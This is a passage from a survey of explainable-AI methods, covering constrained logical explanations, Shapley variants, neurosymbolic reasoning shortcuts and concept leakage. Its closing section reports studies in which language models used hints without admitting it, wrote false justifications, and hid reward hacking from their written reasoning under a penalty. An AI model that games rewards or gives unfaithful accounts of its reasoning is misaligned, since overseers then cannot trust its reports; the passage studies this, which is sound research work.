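Without constraints, marital status alone is a contrastive explanation, since rule 1 would apply if the man were married. The constraint excludes that change because it does not allow a married man who is not in a family. Yu and colleagues give {status, relationship} as the new contrastive explanation. This is minimal only with a second constraint, that every husband is married. Without it, changing relationship alone would be enough, because the man could become a husband while still separated, and rule 3 would apply. With both constraints, he has to become married and a husband at the same time.

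The shorter abductive explanation omits marital status, although the classifier checks it first. That is reasonable for a reader who wants to know which people get the same prediction. The longer version would be better for someone who objects to the use of marital status.

### Extracting the rules from data

Yu and colleagues' program extracts constraints from a dataset by hiding the column of outcomes and treating each remaining feature in turn as the one to predict. A solver looks for short if-then rules that have no exceptions in the data. When several rules are logically equivalent, such as "a married man is a husband" and "a man who is not a husband is not married", the program keeps one and blocks the others.

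They took 24 public datasets and divided the numerical features into four, five or six bands, which produced 62 dataset versions. The program found an average of about 2,000 rules per version and finished within 30 seconds on 59 of the 62. The rules were about 99% accurate on test data.

For the explanations, Yu and colleagues used rules with at most five conditions in total. The table gives the size of the smallest explanation for each test record, averaged over the records. A decision list is an ordered set of rules like the one above. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees. A binarised network is a neural network whose weights can each take only two values.

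| Dataset and model | Abductive, no rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, no rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes), decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Adult, boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Adult, binarised network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Lending, boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |

Adding rules made the abductive explanations of the census models much shorter, but those of the boosted trees for lending could hardly be shortened. The contrastive results matter more for faithfulness to real cases. Without rules, changing a single feature was always enough to change the decision list's prediction for a census record, but some of those changes would have described a person who cannot exist according to the rules.

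Yu and colleagues did not test whether people understand the shorter explanations better. In the wine and mushroom experiment described earlier, cutting a table from six weights to three made no significant difference, so cutting an explanation from seven features to three may help less than it seems.

The same approach could make formal counterfactuals more practical. Ignatiev and colleagues define their guarantee over all inputs, including impossible ones, so constraints that exclude those inputs could shorten the list of features an applicant has to keep unchanged.

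### Showing which rules an explanation used

A reader who is given {relationship, sex} has no way of knowing that it depends on a claim about separated men. Yu and colleagues' program can report this:

1. It checks whether the explanation guarantees the prediction without any rules. If so, it reports that none were needed.
2. Otherwise, it removes one rule and asks the solver whether the guarantee still holds.
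3. If the guarantee fails, it puts the rule back.
4. It repeats this for every rule and reports the ones that remain.

For the separated man, the program would report the rule that a man who is not in a family is separated. Most readers could reject this rule at once, since many men who live outside a family have never married. It has no exceptions in Yu and colleagues' example table, but the table's six records are far too few to support it.

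The reported rules are sufficient and none is unnecessary, but another set might also have worked. If two rules each support the same step, the program keeps the one it tries to remove last.

### Retesting LIME, SHAP and ANCHORS

Constraints also change how often other methods' explanations count as correct. Yu and colleagues tested the features that LIME and SHAP scored as supporting the prediction, and the rules that ANCHORS produced. They counted an explanation as correct if it guaranteed the prediction, then repeated the check using only inputs that satisfied the extracted rules. The table shows the percentage of correct explanations, averaged over the datasets.

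| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, all inputs | 6.06 | 38.26 | 8.20 |
| LIME, permitted inputs | 31.06 | 60.63 | 47.88 |
| SHAP, all inputs | 49.47 | 72.89 | 58.89 |
| SHAP, permitted inputs | 91.72 | 93.75 | 95.00 |
| ANCHORS, all inputs | 24.03 | 13.85 | 6.57 |
| ANCHORS, permitted inputs | 73.85 | 73.00 | 70.10 |

Each comparison tests the same explanations with and without the rules. Many of the counterexamples found without the rules were inputs that the rules exclude, so if the rules are true, that test was too strict.

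Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained many more features than necessary. A long list of features guarantees a prediction more easily than a short one, so SHAP's high percentages don't show that its explanations were concise. The test also ignores the size of the scores, so it is a poor measure of whether SHAP ranks features sensibly.

Constraints also offer some protection against deliberate deception. LIME and SHAP missed the disguised classifiers' discrimination because those classifiers gave unbiased outputs on artificial inputs. An explanation restricted to possible inputs would have to reflect the discrimination, provided the constraints excluded the artificial ones.

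### Explanations that name unused features

Cooper and Amgoud object that constraints can also make explanations misleading. Their example is a classifier that outputs 1 when f1 = 0 and never uses f2, with the constraint that f1 = 1 implies f2 = 1. If f1 means "is a husband" and f2 means "is married", the classifier accepts everyone who is not a husband.

| Husband (f1) | Married (f2) | Output |
|---|---|---|
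| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Impossible |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

For an unmarried applicant, {f1=0} (not a husband) guarantees acceptance. So does {f2=0} (not married), because an unmarried person cannot be a husband. Both are abductive explanations under this constraint, although the classifier ignores marital status. Cooper and Amgoud call {f2=0} superfluous.

In a stranger example from Yu and colleagues, three assessors vote on an application, and a classifier accepts it if at least two vote yes. The first two always vote yes when the third votes no. The third assessor's no vote therefore guarantees acceptance and counts as a complete abductive explanation for it.

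These results follow from how Gorji and Rubin define an explanation. They deliberately require that it not depend on what the model does with impossible inputs. Two models that agree on every possible input therefore have the same explanations, even if one uses marital status and the other uses family relationship.

This is defensible if the aim is to describe how a bank treats people, since the two models' decisions match for every possible applicant. But it does not tell a developer what they need to know to repair the model, or an applicant the actual basis of a decision. The models' decisions could also differ if the constraint stopped being true, for example because the bank began to record relationships differently.

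A decision can have many superfluous explanations. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that uses only one feature, which is 1 exactly when at least k of the other features are 1. With 20 other features and k = 10, an applicant whose features are all 1 has 184,756 explanations that contain only unused features, and one that contains the feature the classifier uses.

Other explanations are redundant rather than superfluous. If a classifier outputs 1 for anyone who is female or pregnant, either fact alone explains its output for a pregnant woman, and the classifier uses both. But because only women can be pregnant, the explanation "female" covers everyone that "pregnant" does.

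### Choosing explanations by coverage

Cooper and Amgoud address this by comparing the coverage of explanations, which is the set of possible inputs that match each one. They discard an explanation if another one also guarantees the prediction and covers all the same inputs and more. In the table above, {f2=0} covers only the first row, while {f1=0} covers the first two, so they keep only {f1=0}. The same test removes all 184,756 superfluous explanations and the redundant one about pregnancy.

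The test cannot distinguish between explanations that cover the same inputs. If f1 and f2 always have the same value, {f1=1} and {f2=1} cover the same inputs, even if the model uses only one of the two features. Cooper and Amgoud's "preferred" version keeps one explanation from each such group, but it might keep the one with the feature the model doesn't use.

Coverage can also favour the wrong feature when there is no tie. In the earlier bank example, the married applicants are exactly those entered as "husband" or "wife". If the bank's model accepts both using only the relationship column, "relationship = husband" guarantees acceptance for a husband. "Status = married" also guarantees it, and covers wives too. The coverage test therefore keeps the explanation about marital status, which the model never uses, and discards the one about relationship.

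Cooper and Amgoud list seven desirable properties. The preferred version is the only definition they compare that uses the whole set of possible inputs and has all seven. None of these properties requires the model to use the features an explanation names.

Another safeguard would be to find an explanation that holds without constraints, then use the constraints only to remove features from it. An abductive explanation found without constraints never includes a feature the model doesn't use, since the program could remove that feature without losing the guarantee. This procedure would keep "relationship = husband" for the bank's applicant and could never produce the third assessor's no vote as a reason for acceptance. Yu and colleagues use the same procedure in their proof that constraints can shorten abductive explanations. But the program has to solve the unconstrained problem first, and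 the result may apply to fewer people than an explanation chosen for coverage.

Readers may prefer a shorter explanation to one with wider coverage. Gorji and Rubin explained a decision tree's prediction for a patient with a head injury. One explanation had three conditions, including that the patient was in the first of seven age groups. Another had four, including that the patient was in neither the sixth nor the seventh group, and it applied to more patients. Gorji and Rubin return both, because requiring the widest coverage could eliminate the shorter one.

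### The cost of adding constraints

Checking whether a set of features guarantees a prediction is co-NP-complete. Checking whether an explanation has the widest coverage is harder, because the program has to look for an input that refutes each rival explanation. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this problem is complete for Π₂ᴾ, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than co-NP. Finding one coverage-based explanation takes at most one coverage check per feature.

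They also offer a version that needs less computation because it checks explanations only against a sample of inputs. With m inputs and n features, finding a coverage-based explanation takes time at most proportional to m²n². This version works on any black box, but its explanations of different predictions can contradict each other. For example, one explanation might be that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young on milk, and another that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. These explanations conflict for a platypus, which does both.

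Even decision trees can become harder to explain under constraints. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) shows that finding one abductive explanation for a tree is fast without constraints but NP-hard with arbitrary constraints. But if each constraint links only two conditions, as "every husband is married" does, all the tasks that were fast without constraints remain fast.

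These are worst cases, and in Yu and colleagues' experiments the extracted rules sometimes saved time. The average time to compute an abductive explanation of a binarised network fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds. For boosted trees, the average hardly changed for abductive explanations and rose from 97 to 151 milliseconds for contrastive ones. The models were small, with 25 trees per class or hidden layers of at most 64 units.

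Audemard et al. (2026) report that few algorithms exist for explaining boosted trees in general, and that these do not scale well. They instead correct a decision tree step by step so that it agrees with the boosted trees on more inputs. Explanations of the corrected tree take less computation, but their guarantees apply only to that tree. State and colleagues accept the same limit for REASONX when it uses a surrogate tree.

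### The same dispute about SHAP

Researchers who use Shapley values have a similar disagreement. To calculate the expected output when only some features are known, a program has to fill in the others. It ignores the known features when computing *marginal* Shapley values, and uses only values that fit the known features when computing *conditional* ones.

Suppose a model outputs f1 and ignores f2, but the two are always equal and are 1 for half the applicants. The average output is 0.5, and an applicant with (1,1) gets 1. With marginal values, revealing f1 raises the expected output by 0.5 and revealing f2 changes nothing, so f1 scores 0.5 and f2 scores 0. With conditional values, revealing either feature also reveals the other, so whichever comes first gets the full 0.5. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

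*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes the argument for marginal values, which is that a feature the model does not use always gets a score of zero. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, argues against marginal values because they depend on the model's output for implausible inputs and can mislead when features are strongly related.

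Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. In their comparison, one approach worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes reporting both, separating the part due to the model from the part due to relationships between features. A formal method could likewise give the reader one explanation with constraints and one without.

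### False rules and rules with exceptions

The guarantee under constraints holds only when the constraints are true. Some are true by definition, such as "anyone over 60 is over 25". *Theories*, a page in the documentation for the software library PyXAI, describes how the program derives such constraints from feature types. Other constraints depend on current practice and may stop being true, as when two drugs that doctors never combine today become a standard treatment in ten years.

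Rules extracted from data are the least reliable. A married man who lives apart from his family would break the rule in the income example. The classifier predicts at least 50,000 for him, although {relationship, sex} is supposed to guarantee a prediction below 50,000. A false rule can also hide a real way to change a prediction, because the program treats the necessary change as impossible.

Rules can be unreliable despite an average accuracy of 99%. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy over all test records, so a rule that applies to only 1% of people would score at least 99% even if it were wrong about all of them. Errors also add up across rules. If a dataset has 2,000 rules that are each wrong for about 0.9% of records, a new record violates 18 of them on average, although a few unusual records may account for most of these violations.

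Both definitions serve those unusual people worst, because both assume that the person in question satisfies every constraint. If someone violates a constraint, no permitted input matches all their values, so the complete list of those values "guarantees" any prediction at all. A program should therefore check the person's record against the rules before explaining a prediction. Yu and colleagues suggest testing the rules on further data and removing those that are not accurate enough, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

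Statistical knowledge, such as "most husbands work full time", does not fit these definitions, because as a constraint it would exclude every husband who works part time. Conditional Shapley values can account for such tendencies, but they do not guarantee a prediction.

### Rules that also correct the model

*Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) uses rules extracted from data to change the model as well as to improve its explanations. The models are decision trees and random forests, in which many trees vote. The program extracts rules that have no exceptions in the data. Rules that relate features to each other become constraints on explanations. Rules that predict the outcome, such as "an applicant with a permanent job and an income over $50,000 gets the loan", change the forest itself. Wherever such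 a rule applies, its conclusion replaces the forest's vote.

The corrected forests predicted better on 12 of 13 datasets. The gain was usually small but exceeded 10% in some cases. The constraints made some explanations more than 96% shorter, though the reduction varied widely between datasets. To keep the computation manageable, the program uses a fast form of reasoning that can miss some consequences of the rules, so it may leave an unnecessary feature in an explanation.

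Some of the shortening may come from gaps in the data. Cooper and Amgoud point out that checking explanations only against a dataset amounts to treating every other input as impossible. Each rule extracted from the data treats some of those inputs as impossible. A combination of feature values that is missing by chance then shortens explanations just as much as one that cannot occur.

The explanations are true of the corrected forest, which may disagree with the original. A bank that adopts the corrected forest can use them for its new decisions. If it used the original forest to reject someone, it still has to explain the original forest.

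## Do models with built-in symbols explain themselves?

A post-hoc explanation comes from a program separate from the model, so it can misdescribe the model. An alternative is to build the model so that it must compute every answer from named concepts. A neural network first predicts the concepts from the raw input, and a second step computes the answer from them. The predicted concepts and the second step are the explanation.

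A concept bottleneck model is one version of this design. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as a concept encoder that predicts the concepts and a classifier head that predicts the label from them. Developers train the encoder on examples in which people have marked the concepts.

Other models use neural predicates, which are statements such as "there is a red light" whose probability comes from a neural network. The model then applies written logical rules to these probabilities to compute the answer. Developers usually train these models on final answers alone, because labeling every concept in every example is expensive.

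### From an image to a decision

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a simplified self-driving car that works as follows:

1. The network receives an image from the dashboard camera.
2. It outputs a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light.
3. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise.
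4. The program adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts for which the rule gives "stop".

In symbols, the probability of an answer y for an image x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x),

where the sum covers every combination of concepts c from which the rules derive y. If the network treats the concepts as independent, the probability that there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability of "stop" is therefore 0.92, and the explanation is that there is probably a red light.

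Suppose the red light is really a shop sign and the road is clear. A user who notices this can set the probability of a red light to 0. The probability of "stop" then falls to 0.2, and the car may go. Editing a SHAP score would not change the decision, because the network does not use the score. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, add that developers can also use such corrections to retrain the model, so that it does not repeat the mistake on similar images.

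Built-in rules can explain a model's answers only if the model still uses them when it runs. Some neurosymbolic methods use rules only during training, to penalise outputs that break them. The trained network then computes its answers without the rules, so users have no chain of reasoning to inspect.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

The strongest objection to these models is that a concept may not mean what its name suggests. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible but gets the concepts wrong.

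In the driving example, pedestrians and red lights both require the car to stop. A network could therefore report a red light whenever it detects either one, and the car would still stop correctly. But when only a pedestrian is crossing, its explanation for stopping would be a red light that isn't there. This mistake becomes dangerous if developers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would treat pedestrians in the road as a red light and drive on.

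A smaller example shows why accuracy cannot reveal the problem. Each input is a pair of images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. The rule is a XOR b, which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The training data include the answer for each pair but no labels for the individual digits. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, it still answers every pair correctly, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ.

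| True digits | Predicted digits | True answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every answer is right even though every digit is wrong, because (1 − a) XOR (1 − b) = a XOR b. Collecting more data would not help, since the table already covers every possible pair.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a model on this task 20 times. All 20 runs learned to give the right answers, but 11 of them had swapped the digits. This is about what one would expect if chance decided between the two solutions, as nothing in the training favours the correct one.

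**Counting the shortcuts.** Marconato and co-authors' 2023 paper shows how to count the solutions. Let α be a mapping from the true concepts to the predicted ones, and let β be the rule. The number of solutions is the number of mappings for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

One of these mappings is correct, and the rest are shortcuts. If the same network reads each image of the XOR task separately, it can read the digits correctly, swap them, always predict 0 or always predict 1. Only the first two always give the right answer, so swapping is the only shortcut. If the network sees both images at once, it can map each of the four pairs to either of the two pairs with the same answer. That allows 2⁴ = 16 solutions, of which 15 are shortcuts.

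Small changes to the rule can remove a shortcut. With three digits instead of two, a network that swaps 0 and 1 everywhere gets every answer wrong, because the swap reverses the answer. With four digits, the swap leaves the answer unchanged, so the shortcut returns. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) tested the four-digit version and found that every model got 50% of the concepts right.

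### How often shortcuts occur

In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tested three neurosymbolic methods on two tasks, with training data that covered every combination of concepts. They kept 30 runs per method that fitted the answers almost perfectly and counted how many had learned a shortcut.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
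| Sum of two handwritten digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |

All six figures dropped to 0% when the researchers made each predicted concept depend only on the matching part of the input. For digits, one can do this by using the same network for each image. This works here because every wrong way of reading the digits one at a time gives a wrong answer for at least one combination.

The shortcuts return when the training data has gaps. In another experiment, the models saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and the digits in each pair were both even or both odd. Even with one network reading both images, the three methods had F1 scores between 85 and 99 for the sums and below 1 for the digits. A model scores 100 when it finds every case of a class without false alarms.

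Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, used a shared network and did not restrict the pairs. Ten training runs on sums produced no shortcuts. Ten runs on products produced 94 cases in which the model misread a digit but still got the product right, and the product was 0 in all of them. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so the model can misread the other digit without penalty. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of 0, all the shortcuts moved to 7. Shortcuts were rare, since the experiment included 40,000 evaluations in total.

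These tasks are artificial, and according to the 2025 overview, it is hard to say how common shortcuts are in real applications. The best evidence in the 2023 paper comes from photographs of real driving scenes, with four possible actions and 21 concepts. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for the actions but only 39.4 for the concepts. Also training it on labelled concepts raised its concept score to 60.5 and lowered its action score to 68.2. Shortcuts are probably not the only cause of the low concept scores, because many errors remained even with the labels. Some of the concept labels were poor, particularly those needed for turning left.

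### Removing shortcuts

One remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues trained models on three pairs of digits. Models that learned only the sums scored 0 on the digits themselves, and models that learned only the products scored between 38 and 78. Models that learned both scored at least 98.

Adding examples to a single task can have the same effect. For example, a network might be trained to read images of the digits 0 to 4 from only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums determine how it must read 0 and 1, but it could still get the other two right while misreading 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) studies this task with extra sums, starting with 0 + 2 = 2. That sum alone rules out both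 misreadings, provided the same network reads both images in each sum.

**Using an ontology.** *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses statements from an ontology, such as "a traffic light is never both red and green", to guide the network towards the right concepts. The method multiplies the weight of the red-and-green combination by e^(−βλ), where λ is the importance of the statement and β is the overall strength of the ontology. A strict version would give that combination a probability of zero.

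With the softer version, a limited error in the ontology has only a limited effect. Song and Hoehndorf prove that strict training can fail because of a single wrong statement, if that statement excludes a combination that actually occurs.

The ontology helps only if it distinguishes between the solutions that the training labels leave open. For two mappings with average violations V₁ and V₂, it favours the first by a factor of

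exp(−β(V₁ − V₂)).

In the XOR case, an ontology might state that every digit is either 0 or 1. The correct mapping and the swap both satisfy this, so the factor is 1 and the ontology does not favour either. Song and Hoehndorf's experiments likewise found gains only when the ontology resolved an ambiguity in the labels. Timing matters too, because the training objective stops favouring one mapping over another once the network is completely certain of its concepts.

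**One labelled image per concept.** If two digits add up to 10, there are nine possible pairs, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) give the network one labelled image of each digit to help it choose a pair. Their program, Soft-PNet, lists combinations that fit the answer and favours those whose digits look most like the labelled images. The table compares Soft-PNet with an earlier method that searches the same kind of list without labelled images.

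| Task | Digits correct, no labelled images | Digits correct, Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits, with gaps in the training data | 27% | 96% |
| Small sudoku grids of handwritten digits | 32% | 99% |

The good results seem to come mostly from the labelled images, since an older method that also used one labelled image per digit did about as well. Unlike that method, Soft-PNet does not require developers to design a new training objective for each task.

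According to the 2025 overview, revised in August 2026, finding effective remedies that don't need much labelling is an open problem. Labelling one image per digit takes little work, but Galván-López and colleagues tested only digits and simple geometric shapes, and pedestrians vary far more in appearance than images of the same handwritten digit do.

When the data don't determine which concepts are right, a model could at least indicate this uncertainty. Most neurosymbolic models cannot do this for XOR because they predict each digit independently. Such a model can only express uncertainty about the digits by giving each one a 50% chance of being 1. All four pairs then have a probability of 25%, so the answer is also uncertain and the model no longer solves the task.

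van Krieken and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the pair as a whole. When the digits differed, it gave (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 50% each. The answer was therefore certain, and the explanation was that the digits differ but the model cannot tell which is which. This required a special training objective that spreads probability evenly over all the pairs that fit the answer.

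### Concept leakage

Labelling the concepts prevents most shortcuts, but a correctly predicted concept can still carry information that does not belong to it, a problem called concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classified people as male partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

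Leakage is possible because the network outputs a number for each concept rather than a yes or no. Suppose a bank's network predicts whether applicants have stable employment. It outputs 0.95 for those with stable jobs who will repay their loans, and 0.75 for those with stable jobs who will not. Both numbers count as "stable", so the network labels both groups correctly. But the next step can use the difference to predict repayment, even though both groups read the same explanation.

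Leakage can also make corrections harmful. If an employer's letter proves that the second kind of applicant has a stable job, a loan officer might raise the 0.75 to 1. The correction is true, but it erases the hint that the applicant would not repay. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that correcting concepts can reduce accuracy in this way. It defines leakage as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0).

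A model that predicts better than the true concepts allow must be getting information from somewhere else. But a model can leak information and still stay within that limit, for example if ordinary mistakes lower its accuracy. A more sensitive test takes the concepts that should matter least for the answer and trains two simple classifiers, one on their true values and one on the model's predicted values. If the classifier trained on the predicted values does better, those values contain extra information.

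*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, which is how much more information each predicted concept carries about the label than its true value does. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label directly from the image, not from its concepts, so a low leakage score does not show that the concepts explain the answer. These figures come from a single training run per design.

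The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the next step, as in the "hard" concept bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. The bank's 0.95 and 0.75 would both become 1. But the model may then perform worse if its list of concepts leaves out something important. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models let the final step use other information from the input, and that removing this access can substantially reduce their performance.

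### How the network produced its concepts

In a November 2026 position paper, Marra and colleagues write that explaining a decision as a chain of concepts and rules is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not show how the network produced its symbols. For example, the car's explanation correctly shows that the rule used a high probability for "red light", but it does not show whether that probability came from a traffic light, a pedestrian or a shop sign. Marra and colleagues still consider models with built-in symbols interpretable by design, provided that the reasoning is not too complex and that the symbols mean the same thing in the network as they do to people.

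To explain the first half, researchers can try to match a network's internal activity to concepts, as they can with networks that have no built-in symbols. One approach uses the small concept networks that Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe. Developers can check these on labelled images, but high accuracy shows only that the main network's activity contains information about a concept. To find out whether the main network uses that information, developers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

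Some methods train a network first and then name its parts. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, describe NeSyFOLD, which converts the activity of an image classifier's filters into on-off values, learns logical rules from those values, and then names each filter. The rules can describe the on-off values accurately even when a filter's name is wrong, so the explanation has the same weakness as a reasoning shortcut.

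**Abductive explanations made of concepts.** Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, combine named concepts with the logic-based approach. An ordinary abductive explanation of an image classifier is a set of pixels, which means little to most readers. Theirs is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the program erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. The method works as follows:

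1. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, turns sentences about a concept such as "harbour" into a list of numbers.
2. A linear formula translates between the classifier's internal activity and CLIP's numbers.
3. The program erases chosen concepts from an image's activity.
4. The rest of the classifier makes a prediction from what remains.

With 150 concepts, the number of combinations to check has 46 digits. The researchers avoid checking them all by assuming that if erasing some concepts leaves the prediction unchanged, restoring any of them will too. One run of the model is then enough to check a set of concepts. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it, so their results lack the guarantee of the formal explanations described earlier. In practice, erasing one concept can also alter others.

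They tested the method on photographs and satellite images. In most cases, ten or fewer explanations covered all the images that a classifier had handled in the same way, such as the deer it recognised correctly. Some explanations were sensible, such as "harbour" for a ship, but others were not. One of the most common for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". They used a language model to classify concepts as relevant or irrelevant, and many explanations contained both kinds.

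An odd concept like "sausage" might reveal a fault in the classifier, but it could also come from the translation into CLIP's numbers. Canizales and colleagues suggest that translation quality may be why one type of classifier seemed to rely on irrelevant concepts more than the others did. Erasing a concept shows that the altered activity matters to the prediction, but not that the concept's name is right. The concepts are also only a list of words, which a program would have to link to an ontology before it could reason with them.

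### How much neurosymbolic research is about explanation

Developers often present neurosymbolic models as explainable, but fewer study explanation. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) cites a review by Colelough and Regli of 167 publications from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 28% dealt with explainability, 63% with learning and inference, and 44% with knowledge representation, and a publication could count towards more than one theme. The 28% includes every publication that addressed explainability, so the share that tested explanations on people may be much smaller.

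The label "neurosymbolic" does not guarantee that a model has built-in symbols. Delvecchio and colleagues screened 172 papers on language and vision from 2017 to 2024 and found that researchers often apply the term to methods that are claimed to reason or to be interpretable but contain no symbolic structure. Many researchers also tested their methods on artificial tasks designed around the method's strengths. The reviewers considered these tasks unsuitable for comparing methods.

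## Can language models replace hand-built knowledge?

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, holds much of the background knowledge that experts write into ontologies. If a patient asks why they should eat fewer cold cuts, it can generate an answer that mentions salt, animal fat and heart disease without anyone mapping a classifier's output to concepts by hand. It can also reword the explanation for a doctor or a child. If this works well enough, building an ontology is hard to justify.

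*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* gives the example of a system that recommends changing a patient's dose and uses SHAP scores to explain the recommendation: age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15. If the system recommends a higher dose, a language model could turn the scores into "The patient's kidneys clear the drug quickly enough to allow a higher dose."

That sentence is easier to use, but it goes beyond the scores, which show only that kidney function pushed the recommended dose up. An accidental pattern in the data could have produced the same score even if the system had not learned how kidneys clear drugs.

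### The case for "explanatory AI"

The paper calls this approach explanatory AI. Conventional methods answer "How did the model arrive at this output?", whereas explanatory AI answers "Why does this make sense?" The researchers see a use for both. For example, a loan officer could keep the feature scores for the regulator and give the applicant a written account. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and a journal accepted a revised version in September 2026.

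The researchers interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and observed them during their normal shifts. The care institution's managers selected staff with varied qualifications and language backgrounds. The researchers also interviewed six AI experts from their own professional network.

The nursing staff wanted plain language, concrete examples, instructions specific to each patient, and help wording their documentation. None of them asked how an algorithm worked, and the researchers conclude that these users cared more about whether they could understand and use an explanation than about its technical fidelity.

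The interviews support a weaker conclusion, because no participant had to choose between a clear explanation that was wrong about a model and a faithful one that was harder to read. Many requests concerned ordinary work, such as applying a bandage or writing notes in a second language, where there is no model to be faithful to. End users rated faithfulness highest when Liao and colleagues asked them about it directly. The researchers also drew mock-ups of explanatory interfaces but have not tested them on users.

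The AI experts were more worried about fidelity. One said that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in medicine. Another said that language models tend to give agreeable answers and may embellish. A third warned that the further a text moves from the model's numbers, the harder it is to trace where a statement came from.

The paper proposes that text explaining another model's decision may leave out secondary factors but must never give a reason that the model's decision logic does not support. As the stakes rise, the text may leave out less, and the system should withhold anything it cannot verify. The sentence about kidneys would therefore be acceptable only as medical background, clearly separated from the system's own reasons.

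The proposal still uses symbolic knowledge. One of its ten design principles is to ground explanations in ontologies and established professional practice. Another is to check the generated text against structured sources.

### Does written reasoning show what the model used?

When a language model explains a separate classifier, a program can at least compare the explanation with the classifier's scores. A language model's explanation of its own answer is harder to check. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text reads like a record of how they reached the answer.

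In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by giving two models hints about the answers to test questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints.

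An explanation can leave out a hint without inventing a reason. Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The 25% and 39% figures may therefore understate how often the reasoning was faithful.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that scores well without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

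| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% rise means 26% more hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement while its behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

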